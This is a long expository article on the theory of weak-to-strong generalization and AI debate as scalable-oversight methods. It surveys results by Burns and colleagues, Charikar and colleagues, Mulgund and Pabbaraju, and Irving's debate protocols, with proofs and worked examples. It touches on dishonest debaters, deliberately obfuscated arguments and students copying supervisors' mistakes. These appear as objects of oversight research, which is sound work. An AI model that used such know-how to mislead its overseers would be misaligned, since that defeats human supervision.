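# Theory of weak-to-strong generalization and debate from outside the frontier AI labs

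## The two published oversight problems and the theorists who took them up

Weak-to-strong generalization and AI debate are two research problems about how to supervise an AI system that is better at a task than its supervisor. Developers train AI models partly on human judgments of the models' output, which works only if people can tell good output from bad. Nobody can reliably grade, for example, a million lines of code they cannot follow. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that keep supervision accurate when the output is too difficult for people to judge unaided.

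Teams at OpenAI published both problems, debate in 2018 and weak-to-strong generalization in December 2023. In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge with limited time and ability, and the problem is whether the judge can decide correctly by watching them. In weak-to-strong generalization, a more capable model is trained on labels (the answers it learns from) supplied by a less capable one, and the problem is whether it can become more accurate than the less capable model despite the mistakes in those labels. OpenAI ran experiments on both problems and, for debate, also drew an analogy to complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they need. Most of the theorems came later, and those on weak-to-strong generalization came almost entirely from universities.

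### A strong student with a weak teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had no broadly superhuman model to experiment on, so they used a small language model to represent the human supervisor and a large one to represent the superhuman system. Their models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, the computation used in a model's first, general round of training.

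Each experiment took three training runs. The researchers began by finetuning a small model on true answers, finetuning being further training of a pretrained model on one task. This small model is the weak teacher, and its predictions on fresh examples are the weak labels. They then finetuned a large model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone. For comparison they also finetuned the large model on true labels and called the resulting accuracy the strong ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) combines the three accuracies:

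$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1. In a side experiment on photographs, the teacher was AlexNet, an old image classifier that was right on 56.6% of the test images. A student built on a large modern vision model reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on true ones, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or about 42%. A smaller student reached 60.7% from AlexNet's labels and 63.7% from true ones, a PGR of 58%. The larger student gained more points over the teacher but had the lower PGR, because PGR compares that gain with the gain the same student makes from true labels.

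The main experiments covered three kinds of task. For the first, Burns and colleagues turned 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, into yes-or-no questions. The second was chess puzzles, in which the model had to find the best first move. The third was reward modelling, in which the model had to predict which of two chatbot replies a human rater preferred. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

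| Task | PGR from plain finetuning | Effect of a larger student | Remedy that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rises | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero for the smallest teachers, above 40% for some small gaps | PGR falls | Passing labels up through models of intermediate size |
| Reward modelling | Roughly 10%, almost never above 20% | Little improvement | Extra finetuning on the replies, without the ratings |

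With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median share of the performance gap recovered across the 22 datasets was about 25%, which the confidence loss raised to nearly 80%. The headline claim that GPT-4, trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, typically recovers about half the gap on language tasks is therefore generous.

A loss is the penalty that training tries to reduce. Plain finetuning penalises the student for each departure from the weak label. The confidence loss mixes in a second penalty, which treats the student's own current answer, rounded to a firm yes or no, as though it were the label:

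$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(\text{student}, \text{weak label}) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(\text{student}, \text{student's rounded answer})$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a predicted probability that misses its target, and the weight α rose to 0.75 for the largest students. A student can therefore keep a confident prediction that contradicts its teacher's label. Burns and colleagues set the threshold for rounding predictions so that exactly half of each batch of examples counted as a yes, which uses the knowledge that their datasets contained equal numbers of yes and no answers. They report that this balancing made little difference for most pairs of models but a significant one in a few settings.

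### What the experiments left unexplained

The central surprise was that students beat their teachers at all, which happened in nearly every setting and at almost every combination of sizes. Burns and colleagues wrote that it was "not obvious why this should happen." They suggested informally that weak labels elicit knowledge the student already has. They also reasoned that with unlimited data, a student that simply fits the weak labels should copy the teacher perfectly and score a PGR of zero, but they gave no derivation for either idea.

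Students also overfitted to the weak labels. When a student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on true labels often rose early in training and then dropped well before it had seen the whole dataset once. The student was learning the teacher's habits of error, rather than memorising particular training examples as in ordinary overfitting. Stopping training when accuracy on true labels peaked added about 5 percentage points of PGR in reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. Burns and colleagues call this cheating because finding the peak requires the true labels. Stopping based on agreement with the weak labels, which doesn't require true labels, gained 10 points less on the language tasks.

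A fourth observation, that a student's gain scales directly with its disagreement with the teacher, has mixed support. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, credit the OpenAI experiments with showing this. The language results fit, since larger students agreed less with their teachers, especially where the teachers were wrong, and recovered more of the gap. The confidence loss also lowered agreement while raising accuracy. The chess results fit badly. Larger students again agreed less with their teachers, but with the smallest teachers, accuracy stayed flat as students grew. A student can disagree with its teacher by making new mistakes, so disagreement alone doesn't guarantee a gain, and a theory of the link has to explain when disagreement helps.

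The kind of error in the labels mattered as well as the number of errors. In one synthetic test, Burns and colleagues gave the teacher a subset of the student's own inputs, so that the student could reproduce the teacher exactly. The student barely improved on the teacher. When they instead flipped true labels at random until the error rate was the same, the student far surpassed its labels. In the most extreme test, they wrote the teacher's answer into the question. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 with plain finetuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss.

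Those results bear on the first of two differences that "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" acknowledges between its setup and the real problem. The first, imitation saliency, is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so they may easily copy human mistakes, whereas the students in the experiments had no particular practice at imitating small language models. The second, pretraining leakage, is that the students had read human text that covered many of the test tasks, at least indirectly, and a superhuman ability that no text displays might be harder to draw out. The photograph experiment partly answers this second worry, because its vision models saw no classification labels in pretraining. Nothing in the paper answers the worry about imitation, and the test in which the question contained the answer suggests that it is serious.

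### Two debaters and a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes improving the supervisor's judgment rather than relying on the student to surpass it. In its zero-sum game, two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge decides who said the most true and useful things. Developers would run these debates during training, and a finished system could answer without a debate.

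Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees this single line of argument rather than a full comparison of the two places. The debaters pick that line because each wants to expose the other's weakest point. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a master's move but can count the score once two masters have played the game out.

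"AI safety via debate" depends on its central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie," which it treats as an empirical matter that could hold in some settings and fail in others. If the claim holds, honesty is the winning strategy, and training two systems against each other should push both towards it. The evidence in 2018 was thin. In the one formal experiment, a judge program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit named it correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest and a dishonest player took turns choosing the pixels, and the dishonest player had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest player won on 88.9% of images. The players chose pixels by searching through possible moves, and neither could misstate a pixel, so the experiment provides little evidence about arguments in words.

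### The basic notions in the theorems

Theory about weak labels mostly uses the language of statistics. The *squared error* between two functions $f$ and $g$ is $\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]$, the average squared difference between their outputs over all inputs. The student's true error is the squared error between the student and the truth, and its error on the weak labels is the squared error between the student and the teacher's predictions.

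*Features* are the numbers that a pretrained network computes from an input such as a text or picture. A *linear model on fixed features* predicts with a weighted sum of those numbers, and training adjusts only the weights. Many of the theorems concern this simplified student. Burns and colleagues found that such students show the same broad trends as fully finetuned ones, but on a subset of the language tasks, linear models trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy against 82% for full finetuning. Finetuning on weak labels before fitting a linear model to true labels gave 78%. The finetuning had improved the features, an effect that a theory with fixed features cannot express. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) defend the linear model in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, arguing that finetuning tends to behave almost linearly in the network's parameters, so the same mathematics applies with a different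 choice of features.

Debate theory uses concepts from the study of computation. An algorithm runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the length n of its input, such as n² or n³. An exponential algorithm might need 2ⁿ steps, so one extra symbol of input doubles the work. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. For example, a large sudoku may be hard to solve, but a completed grid is easy to check. *PSPACE* is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. It includes all of NP, as well as problems such as perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. Irving and colleagues proved that a polynomial-time judge can decide any PSPACE problem by watching an ideally played debate.

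Debate theorists model human judgment as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Whether a contract clause is acceptable, for example, depends on what competent people would say about it, and nobody has written that judgment as a program whose steps a proof could analyze. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) lets both the debaters and the judge consult the oracle. A debater's question represents a model's own prediction of what a person would say, while the judge's question represents asking an actual person, so the number of questions the judge asks measures human labour.

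This convention makes a strong implicit assumption. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that such analyses treat human judgments as defining what is correct. The oracle may be random in some versions, but it cannot be biased, because there is no separate truth to compare it with. The weak teacher is nearly the opposite, since work on weak-to-strong generalization studies the teacher's errors.

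### Who did the theory

University theorists took up the OpenAI results on weak labels within months. In May 2024, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, working at MIT and Northwestern, presented error bounds in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* as a step towards understanding the effects that Burns and colleagues had measured. They also explained why standard theories of noisy labels are inadequate here. Those theories assume that a random process corrupts the answers, but a weak teacher gets particular examples wrong every time, and its mistakes follow patterns that a student could learn.

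Charikar and Pabbaraju were at Stanford, and their co-author Shiragur was at Microsoft Research. Wu and Sahai, at Berkeley, followed in October 2024 with *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (2024). Early in 2025, *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025), from the University of Illinois Chicago and Stanford, extended the Stanford result to other measures of error. Dong and colleagues at New York University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Princeton also wrote on the subject early that year. Further work came from groups in Chicago, at McGill and elsewhere. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) cites four theory papers on the subject from the 2025 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS, two leading machine-learning conferences.

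Debate, by contrast, has developed mainly at the AI labs and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and largely through Irving's work. Irving was at OpenAI for the 2018 proposal and at Google DeepMind for the 2023 paper, whose authors all worked there. He was at the UK institute for *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), which presents a protocol designed to handle false arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. Academics joined the work with that paper's July 2026 revision, which adds Chen of Berkeley and Li and Xun of the University of Texas at Austin. A footnote credits the three with finding and fixing an error in the main theorem.

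More university researchers joined this work during 2026. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) had co-authors at Haifa and Rutgers. In July, Chen, Kalai and Xi, all at MIT, published *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which questioned whether it is realistic to assume two equally able debaters, one of them truthful, and built protocols with a single AI instead. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) builds on the MIT protocols, and *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) examines whether an AI can prove its answer while keeping its evidence private. In October, the three academics who had repaired the prover-estimator theorem joined Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind to publish a replacement for the prover-estimator protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026).

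"Outside the labs" is therefore a matter of degree. The UK institute's Alignment Project funded the MIT work, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of a collaboration with Australia's AI Safety Institute. Outside theorists working on debate also extend, repair or dispute theorems that lab researchers proved first, and their results are hard to understand without those theorems. An account of the outside work has to include the lab results and say throughout who wrote what.

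### Explaining a finding and predicting one

A theory explains a finding if it was derived after experimenters published the finding, and predicts it if it was derived before anyone had measured the result. The difference matters because a measurement can contradict a prediction, while a theorist who already knows the result can choose assumptions that lead to it, perhaps without noticing. Several incompatible theories may all explain the same finding in this way.

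By this standard, deriving the fact that students beat their teachers counts as explanation, since every theorist named above who worked on weak labels already had the 2023 results. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) acknowledges that the results it explains came first. It cites the finding on early stopping as motivation for part of its analysis and suggests why extra finetuning on task-related text had helped. Such explanations are still useful because they specify the conditions under which an effect should appear, and researchers can then examine cases where those conditions fail.

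Some cases are borderline. Dong and colleagues derived that a student gains more when its features overlap less with the teacher's, but they cite a concurrent experimental study by Goel and others that found weaker gains between more similar models, so neither result clearly came first. Charikar and colleagues use "predict" in another sense. Their formula estimates a student's gain from its error on the weak labels, which one can compute without knowing any true answers. Researchers can therefore test the formula on each new pair of models, even though the phenomenon itself was already known.

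Debate theorists have had fewer measurements to explain. Their theorems guarantee that an honest debater wins if the problem, the debaters and the judge meet certain requirements. The theorems can be used to predict how real systems behave only once someone has shown that a real problem and a real judge meet those requirements.

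## Misfit as a measure of the student's gain

On language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that the students that agreed least with their teachers tended to gain the most, but they had no formula relating disagreement to gain. Charikar and colleagues proved one for students that predict a number, such as how soluble a molecule is, rather than choose between categories. Under three conditions, the student's error is lower than its teacher's by at least the misfit, which is the error the student still makes on the teacher's labels after training.

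### The theorem

Let $f$ be the true function, $w$ the weak teacher's function and $s$ the student's function after training on the weak labels. Write $d(a,b)$ for the squared error between two functions $a$ and $b$. Theorem 1 is then

$$d(s,f)\le d(w,f)-d(w,s).$$

The left side is the student's true error. On the right, $d(w,f)$ is the teacher's true error and $d(w,s)$ is the misfit. Estimating the misfit requires only unlabelled inputs, but estimating either true error also requires the true answers.

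Charikar and colleagues treat finetuning as choosing a simple function of features fixed during pretraining. They compare it to learning Italian, which is easier for someone who knows Spanish and French than for someone who knows only one language. In their framework, a strong model is one whose features make the task simple.

Let $V$ be the set of all functions that the student can compute after some finetuning. The theorem assumes realizability, which means that $V$ contains the true function. It also assumes that $V$ is convex, meaning that every weighted average of two functions in $V$ is also in $V$, and that training finds the function in $V$ with the smallest error on the weak labels, averaged over all possible inputs rather than a finite sample. The teacher can be any function, with any pattern of mistakes.

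### The proof

Under these assumptions, training is a projection that replaces the teacher's function with the nearest function in $V$. The theorem then follows from geometry. If $s$ is the point of a convex set nearest to an outside point $w$, and $f$ is any other point of the set, the triangle $w$, $s$, $f$ has an angle of at least 90 degrees at $s$. So, by the inequality form of the Pythagorean theorem, the squares of the two sides that meet at $s$ add up to at most the square of the third side.

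To prove it, split the teacher's error at the student. Since $w-f=(w-s)+(s-f)$,

$$d(w,f)=d(w,s)+d(s,f)+2\,\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(s-f)].$$

The theorem follows if the last term is never negative. To check this, move a small fraction $\lambda$ of the way from $s$ towards $f$, to the function $s_\lambda=s+\lambda(f-s)$. Realizability puts $f$ in $V$, and $s_\lambda$ is a weighted average of $s$ and $f$, so convexity puts $s_\lambda$ in $V$ too. No function in $V$ is closer to $w$ than $s$ is, so

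$$d(w,s)\le d(w,s_\lambda)=d(w,s)+2\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(s-f)]+\lambda^2 d(s,f).$$

Cancel $d(w,s)$ from both sides, divide by $\lambda$ and let $\lambda$ shrink to zero. What remains is $\mathbb{E}[(w-s)(s-f)]\ge 0$, which completes the proof.

If the student is a linear model on fixed features, $s_\lambda$ stays in $V$ even when $\lambda$ is negative. The same argument then shows that the term is also at most zero, so it equals zero and the gain is exactly the misfit.

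### An example in the plane

Let each point of a plane represent a function, and let squared distance represent squared error. Suppose the student can reach only the horizontal axis, the truth is at (1, 0) and the teacher is at (1.3, 0.4). The teacher's error is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. Training moves the student to the point on the axis nearest the teacher, (1.3, 0). The misfit is 0.4² = 0.16, and the student's error is 0.3² = 0.09, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit.

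The student cannot express the vertical part of the teacher's mistake, so it avoids that part, but it copies the horizontal part in full, and more weak labels would not remove it. A student that could reach the whole plane would match the teacher exactly, so it would have no misfit and no gain. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses such a student, a network of unlimited width. The network reproduces its teacher if it is trained to the end, and it improves on the teacher only if training stops early.

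The theorem shows when a student with unlimited weak labels will copy its teacher, as Burns and colleagues informally expected. It will if it can express the teacher's function, but a student that can express the truth and not the teacher's mistakes will gain however many labels it is trained on. The theorem also supports their worry about imitation. A model that is very good at predicting human mistakes can express those mistakes, so the theorem does not guarantee any gain on them.

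The theorem does less to explain why larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes. Burns and colleagues observed greater misfit in larger students, but if a larger student can compute everything that a smaller one can, it can fit the weak labels at least as well, so its misfit should be no greater. Within this framework, the increase must come from different features or an imperfect fit to limited data, and the theorem doesn't specify how either changes with model size.

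### When the student cannot express the truth

Now move the truth off the axis and leave the teacher and student where they were.

| Truth | Teacher's error | Misfit | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| (1, 0.2) | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0 |
| (1, 0.4) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | −0.16 |

The misfit is the same in all three rows, but the student beats the teacher in one, ties in another and loses in the last. When the truth is (1, 0.4), the teacher's height is exactly right and the student discards it. Misfit alone therefore does not show whether the student gained.

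*Accuracy Is Not Value* gives an exact formula for students that are linear models on fixed features:

$$\text{gain}=d(w,s)-2\,\mathbb{E}[f\,(w-s)].$$

The difference $w-s$ is the part of the teacher's labels that the student failed to reproduce, and the subtracted term measures how much of the truth lies in that part. Under realizability the term is zero. With the truth at (1, 0.4), the misfit is 0.16 and the term is 0.32, so the student's gain is $0.16 - 0.32 = -0.16$, which is a loss.

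The formula also shows that a student can gain even when realizability fails, if the failure is small relative to the misfit. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest true error that any function in $V$ achieves, which is the student's error after training on unlimited true labels. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the subtracted term is at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon\, d(w,s)}$, so a gain is certain whenever the misfit is more than four times $\varepsilon$. The middle row of the table is the borderline case, with $\varepsilon=0.04$ and a misfit of 0.16.

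Checking that condition requires $\varepsilon$, which can't be computed without true labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves that unlabelled data cannot replace them. The proof constructs two worlds with identical inputs, teachers and students but different true labels. Training on one of the teachers yields a gain of −1 in one world and 3 in the other. Any procedure that uses no true labels must, in at least one of the two worlds, get the sign of a gain wrong at least half the time. A limited set of true labels is enough to estimate the subtracted term by averaging the product of each label and $w-s$. The closer the gain is to zero, the more labels this takes.

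### Training the last layer or the whole network

Convexity holds when developers freeze a pretrained network and train only its last layer. The student then computes weighted sums of fixed features, and an average of two such sums is another weighted sum of the same features.

It fails when they train every layer. The average of two networks' outputs is usually a function that no single network of the same size can compute, although a network twice as wide could. *Topological properties of the set of functions generated by neural networks* (2018) proves that the functions a fixed-size network can compute do not form a convex set for any activation function in common use (the nonlinear step that each unit applies). For many of these activation functions, including ReLU and sigmoid, the set remains non-convex even after adding every function within a fixed distance of it, however large that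 distance.

Training can leave the student worse than its teacher even when the student could express the truth perfectly. With the truth still at (1, 0) and the teacher at (1.3, 0.4), suppose the student can reach only two points, the truth and (1.7, 0.6). The truth is at squared distance 0.25 from the teacher and the other point is at 0.20, so training picks the other point. The student's squared error is then 0.85, more than three times the teacher's 0.25.

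Charikar and colleagues tested a mild violation of convexity by applying a nonlinear function (tanh, ReLU or sigmoid) to the output of the trained layer. In all three cases, the gain still closely matched the misfit. The features stayed frozen, so the experiment did not test what happens when the whole network is trained.

Realizability and convexity are difficult to satisfy together in practice. Freezing the features makes $V$ convex but also smaller, so it is less likely to contain the true function. In the OpenAI experiments, linear models fell well short of full finetuning even with true labels, so for most of those tasks the last layer alone could not express the best available answer. Training every layer adds functions to $V$ but breaks convexity. If Dong and colleagues are right that finetuning is almost linear in a network's parameters, convexity would hold approximately for full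 finetuning as well. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) avoids both assumptions by including an extra term in its bound.

### Limited data

Real students see a finite number of weak labels, and their features never fit the truth perfectly. Theorem 2 allows for both. Suppose that $\hat{s}$ is the function in $V$ that best fits $n$ weakly labelled examples, and that the outputs of all the functions involved stay within fixed limits. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

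$$d(\hat{s},f)\le d(w,f)-d(w,\hat{s})+O(\sqrt{\varepsilon})+O\!\left(\frac{C}{n}\right)^{1/4}+O\!\left(\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Here $C$ measures the complexity of the functions that finetuning chooses among, and the $O$ notation omits constant factors. The term in $\varepsilon$ comes from imperfect features, and the terms in $n$ come from having a finite sample.

These corrections shrink slowly. The sampling terms involve fourth roots, so halving them takes sixteen times as many labels, and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 contributes a term of order 0.1. In the plane, with the truth at (1, 0.4), the explicit terms in the proof add up to 0.80, so the theorem guarantees only that the student's error is at most 0.73. The student's actual error is 0.25 and the teacher's is 0.09, so the bound holds but is too loose to show whether the student improved on the teacher.

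Theorem 2 also treats a shortage of labels as purely harmful, although a shortage can help the student. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) studies a linear student with the same features and training rule as its teacher. Given unlimited weak labels, this student would copy the teacher exactly. With an intermediate number, it can beat the teacher, because it has enough labels to learn the signal but too few to copy all the noise. Zeinalpour and Najafi note that a large study of language models, by Busbridge and others, also found that extra teacher-labelled examples eventually remove the student's advantage. Theorem 2 is compatible with such gains but cannot predict them, because it gives only an upper bound on the student's error.

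### The experiments

Charikar and colleagues first tested the inequality on synthetic data. They used a randomly initialised five-layer network to generate the true features and defined each task as a linear function of those features. The teacher was a two-layer network and the student an eight-layer one. Both learned their features by pretraining on ten tasks with 2,000 examples each. They then froze these features and ran the weak-to-strong procedure on 100 new tasks. In another version, they made both models by adding random noise to the true network's weights, with less noise for the student. In a third, they gave the student the true features.

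In all three versions, the gain was almost exactly equal to the misfit, for misfits up to about 0.35. The version with the true features is the weakest evidence, because a linear student that can express the truth must gain exactly its misfit. The match there mainly shows that training came close to the best fit. The other two versions are more informative because the student's features were only approximately right.

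The tests on real data used three molecular datasets, ESOL, FreeSolv and Lipop, where the task was to predict physical properties such as solubility. The student was MolBERT, a twelve-layer model pretrained on molecules for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The eight teachers had two layers each, widths from 8 to 96, and only two epochs of pretraining. The gain again tracked the misfit, and it largely did so on text as well, where students of 110 million and 335 million parameters scored essays by English learners and rated French reviews of public services.

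The match on molecules was looser than "tracked" suggests. On Lipop, the student's average error exceeded the teacher's error minus the misfit by 0.04 to 0.17 for all eight teachers. Theorem 1 would rule this out if its conditions held exactly. On ESOL, the misfit was larger than the teacher's error for four of the eight teachers, so the theorem would have required the student's squared error to be negative, which is impossible. Charikar and colleagues acknowledge that the correction terms must be substantial there.

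#### When the smaller model is the strong one

The researchers also swapped the roles, so that the eight-layer network taught the two-layer one. The student now lost accuracy instead of gaining it, by about the amount of its misfit. This follows from the exact formula in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. An almost perfect teacher gives almost perfect labels, so whatever the student fails to reproduce is a correct answer, and the gain becomes minus the misfit.

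The same reversal also appeared without any swap when pretraining data were scarce. Charikar and colleagues restored the two-layer teacher and the eight-layer student but cut pretraining from ten tasks to five, and from 2,000 examples per task to 250. They kept 2,000 examples for each finetuning stage. The student now did worse than its teacher, because the simpler network had learned better features from the limited data. They conclude that "weak" and "strong" should refer to the quality of a model's features rather than its size or expressive power. The result also bears on realizability in practice, since a developer cannot assume that a larger model's features suit the task better.

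### Choosing among teachers

The theorem suggests a way to choose among several weak teachers. A developer would train one student on each teacher's labels, subtract each student's misfit from its teacher's true error, and deploy the student with the smallest result. When the theorem's conditions hold, that difference is an upper limit on the student's error, so the rule picks the student with the lowest limit. The proposal was new and went beyond what Burns and colleagues had measured. Charikar and colleagues tested it on the molecules.

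| Dataset | Width of the teacher the rule picks | Error of its student | Lowest error of any student | Error with the widest teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 96 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | 96 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | 32 | 5.00 | 3.84 | 4.78 |

The rule picked the best student on Lipop and ESOL. On FreeSolv it picked the fourth best of eight, with an error 30% above the lowest. Choosing the widest teacher would have done as well on the first two datasets and slightly better on FreeSolv, but the FreeSolv results varied so much between splits of the data that this last difference means little. The rule's full rankings were less accurate than its top choices. On ESOL, for example, the teacher it ranked last produced the fourth-best student. These tests show that the rule is reasonable, but not that it improves on the much simpler rule of choosing the widest teacher.

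A larger problem is that the rule requires each teacher's true error. Measuring that error takes true answers on inputs like those the student will face, and anyone who has those answers can test the students directly. The rule would save work only if the teachers' errors were already known from another source. In the case that motivates the research, people cannot check the answers, so they cannot measure the teacher's error or the student's.

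Ignoring the teacher's error and choosing by misfit alone does not work either, even when the student can certainly express the truth. In the plane example, with the truth somewhere on the horizontal axis, a teacher at (1.3, 0.4) gives a misfit of 0.16, and a teacher at (0.8, 0.1) gives 0.01. If the truth is at (1, 0), the students' errors are 0.09 and 0.04, so the teacher with the smaller misfit is the better choice. If the truth is at (1.2, 0), the errors are 0.01 and 0.16, and the other teacher is far better. In both cases the misfits correctly give each student's gain over its own teacher, but they don't show which student is more accurate. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves in general that unlabelled data can determine every gain and still leave the best teacher unknown.

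Other researchers looked for signals that require neither true labels nor a trained student. Goel and others (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that misfit can be measured only after weak-to-strong training, and report that the similarity between teacher and student predicts gains beforehand. Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object that the misfit analysis leaves out the teacher's features. They propose a measure that compares the teacher's and student's features without task labels, and report that it correlates strongly with students' performance in tests that included 52 language models.

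## Averaging over models and other losses

The squared-error theorem of Charikar and colleagues covers students that predict a number. Many of the tasks on which Burns and colleagues found gains were yes-or-no questions, where a model outputs a probability and training minimises cross-entropy. The proof fails here for two reasons. Cross-entropy is not a squared distance, so the ordinary Pythagorean theorem does not apply to it. The set of functions the student can learn is also no longer convex, even when developers train only the last layer. A classifier passes its weighted sum of features through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The average of two steep S-curves that rise at different points has two rises with a flat stretch between them, and no single S-curve has that shape.

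Mulgund and Pabbaraju handled other losses by using a more general notion of distance, and they handled the lack of convexity by training a mixture of models.

### Bregman divergences

A Bregman divergence measures how far apart two points are with the help of a bowl-shaped (strictly convex) function $\phi$. Draw the tangent to $\phi$ at $b$, then measure how far the curve lies above that tangent at $a$:

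$$D(a,b)=\phi(a)-\phi(b)-\phi'(b)(a-b).$$

Choosing $\phi(a)=a^2$ gives the squared error $(a-b)^2$. Choosing $\phi(p)=p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probabilities:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=p\log\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The cross-entropy of a prediction $q$ against a true probability $p$ equals $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ plus a term that depends only on $p$. A model that lowers either the cross-entropy or the KL divergence therefore lowers the other by the same amount.

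Unlike squared error, KL divergence depends on the order of its arguments. $\text{KL}(0.6\,\|\,0.99)$ is 1.18, but $\text{KL}(0.99\,\|\,0.6)$ is 0.46.

Every Bregman divergence obeys a version of the Pythagorean inequality for convex sets, provided the projection runs in the right direction. Let $f$ be the truth, $w$ the teacher and $s$ the student in a convex class $V$ that minimises $\text{KL}(s\,\|\,w)$. If $V$ contains the truth, Mulgund and Pabbaraju's theorem gives, on average over inputs,

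$$\text{KL}(f\,\|\,s)\le\text{KL}(f\,\|\,w)-\text{KL}(s\,\|\,w).$$

The truth is the first argument of the KL divergence in the two error terms, as in ordinary training, but the student is the first argument in the misfit term. Ordinary finetuning on weak labels minimises $\text{KL}(w\,\|\,s)$, so the theorem does not cover it. To get the guarantee, a developer has to minimise $\text{KL}(s\,\|\,w)$ instead.

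Suppose the teacher gives an answer a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.99. The ordinary penalty is 1.18 and the reversed penalty is 0.46. If the teacher is at 0.99 and the student at 0.6, the two penalties swap. Compared with the ordinary loss, the reversed loss gives a smaller penalty when the student is confident and the teacher is unsure, and a larger one when the teacher is confident and the student is unsure. That should help when the teacher's confident answers are mostly right, and hurt when the teacher is confidently wrong.

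### Mixtures of models

To get around the lack of convexity, Mulgund and Pabbaraju put $k$ last layers on the same frozen features and average their probabilities with learned weights. As $k$ grows, the set of these mixtures approaches the smallest convex set that contains the original class. If the original class contains the truth and its predictions stay away from 0 and 1, the inequality holds up to an error term of order $\sqrt{c/k}$, where $c$ is the number of classes. Ignoring constants, 100 layers give a term of 0.14 for a yes-or-no task and 3.2 for the thousand classes of the ImageNet photo dataset. The theorem also assumes that training finds nearly the best mixture, which is uncertain because the reversed loss is not a convex function of the layers' weights.

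The experiments used $k=100$. On synthetic tasks with between 2 and 100 classes, the gain roughly equalled the misfit, with more scatter at 100 classes. For text, GPT-2 was the teacher for three larger models of the same family on four datasets. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher, and larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss. For images, AlexNet was the teacher for two newer vision models. On ImageNet, the better student exceeded the 64.2% accuracy that Burns and colleagues had reached from AlexNet's labels with ordinary cross-entropy and a single last layer.

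On the real datasets, however, the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attribute this largely to a failure of realizability, since students trained on true labels still had a substantial test loss. When they measured every loss against the predictions of the best true-label student instead of the truth, the gain followed the misfit much more closely. This supports the geometry, but the test replaces the truth with something the student can express. The theorem also concerns loss, not accuracy, and a student can lower its loss by giving its wrong answers lower probability, without correcting any of them.

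### The choice of loss

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice*, independently proved the same inequality. They also derived a version for limited data in which the sampling terms shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of weak labels. Halving those terms takes four times as many labels, compared with sixteen times in the earlier bound for squared error.

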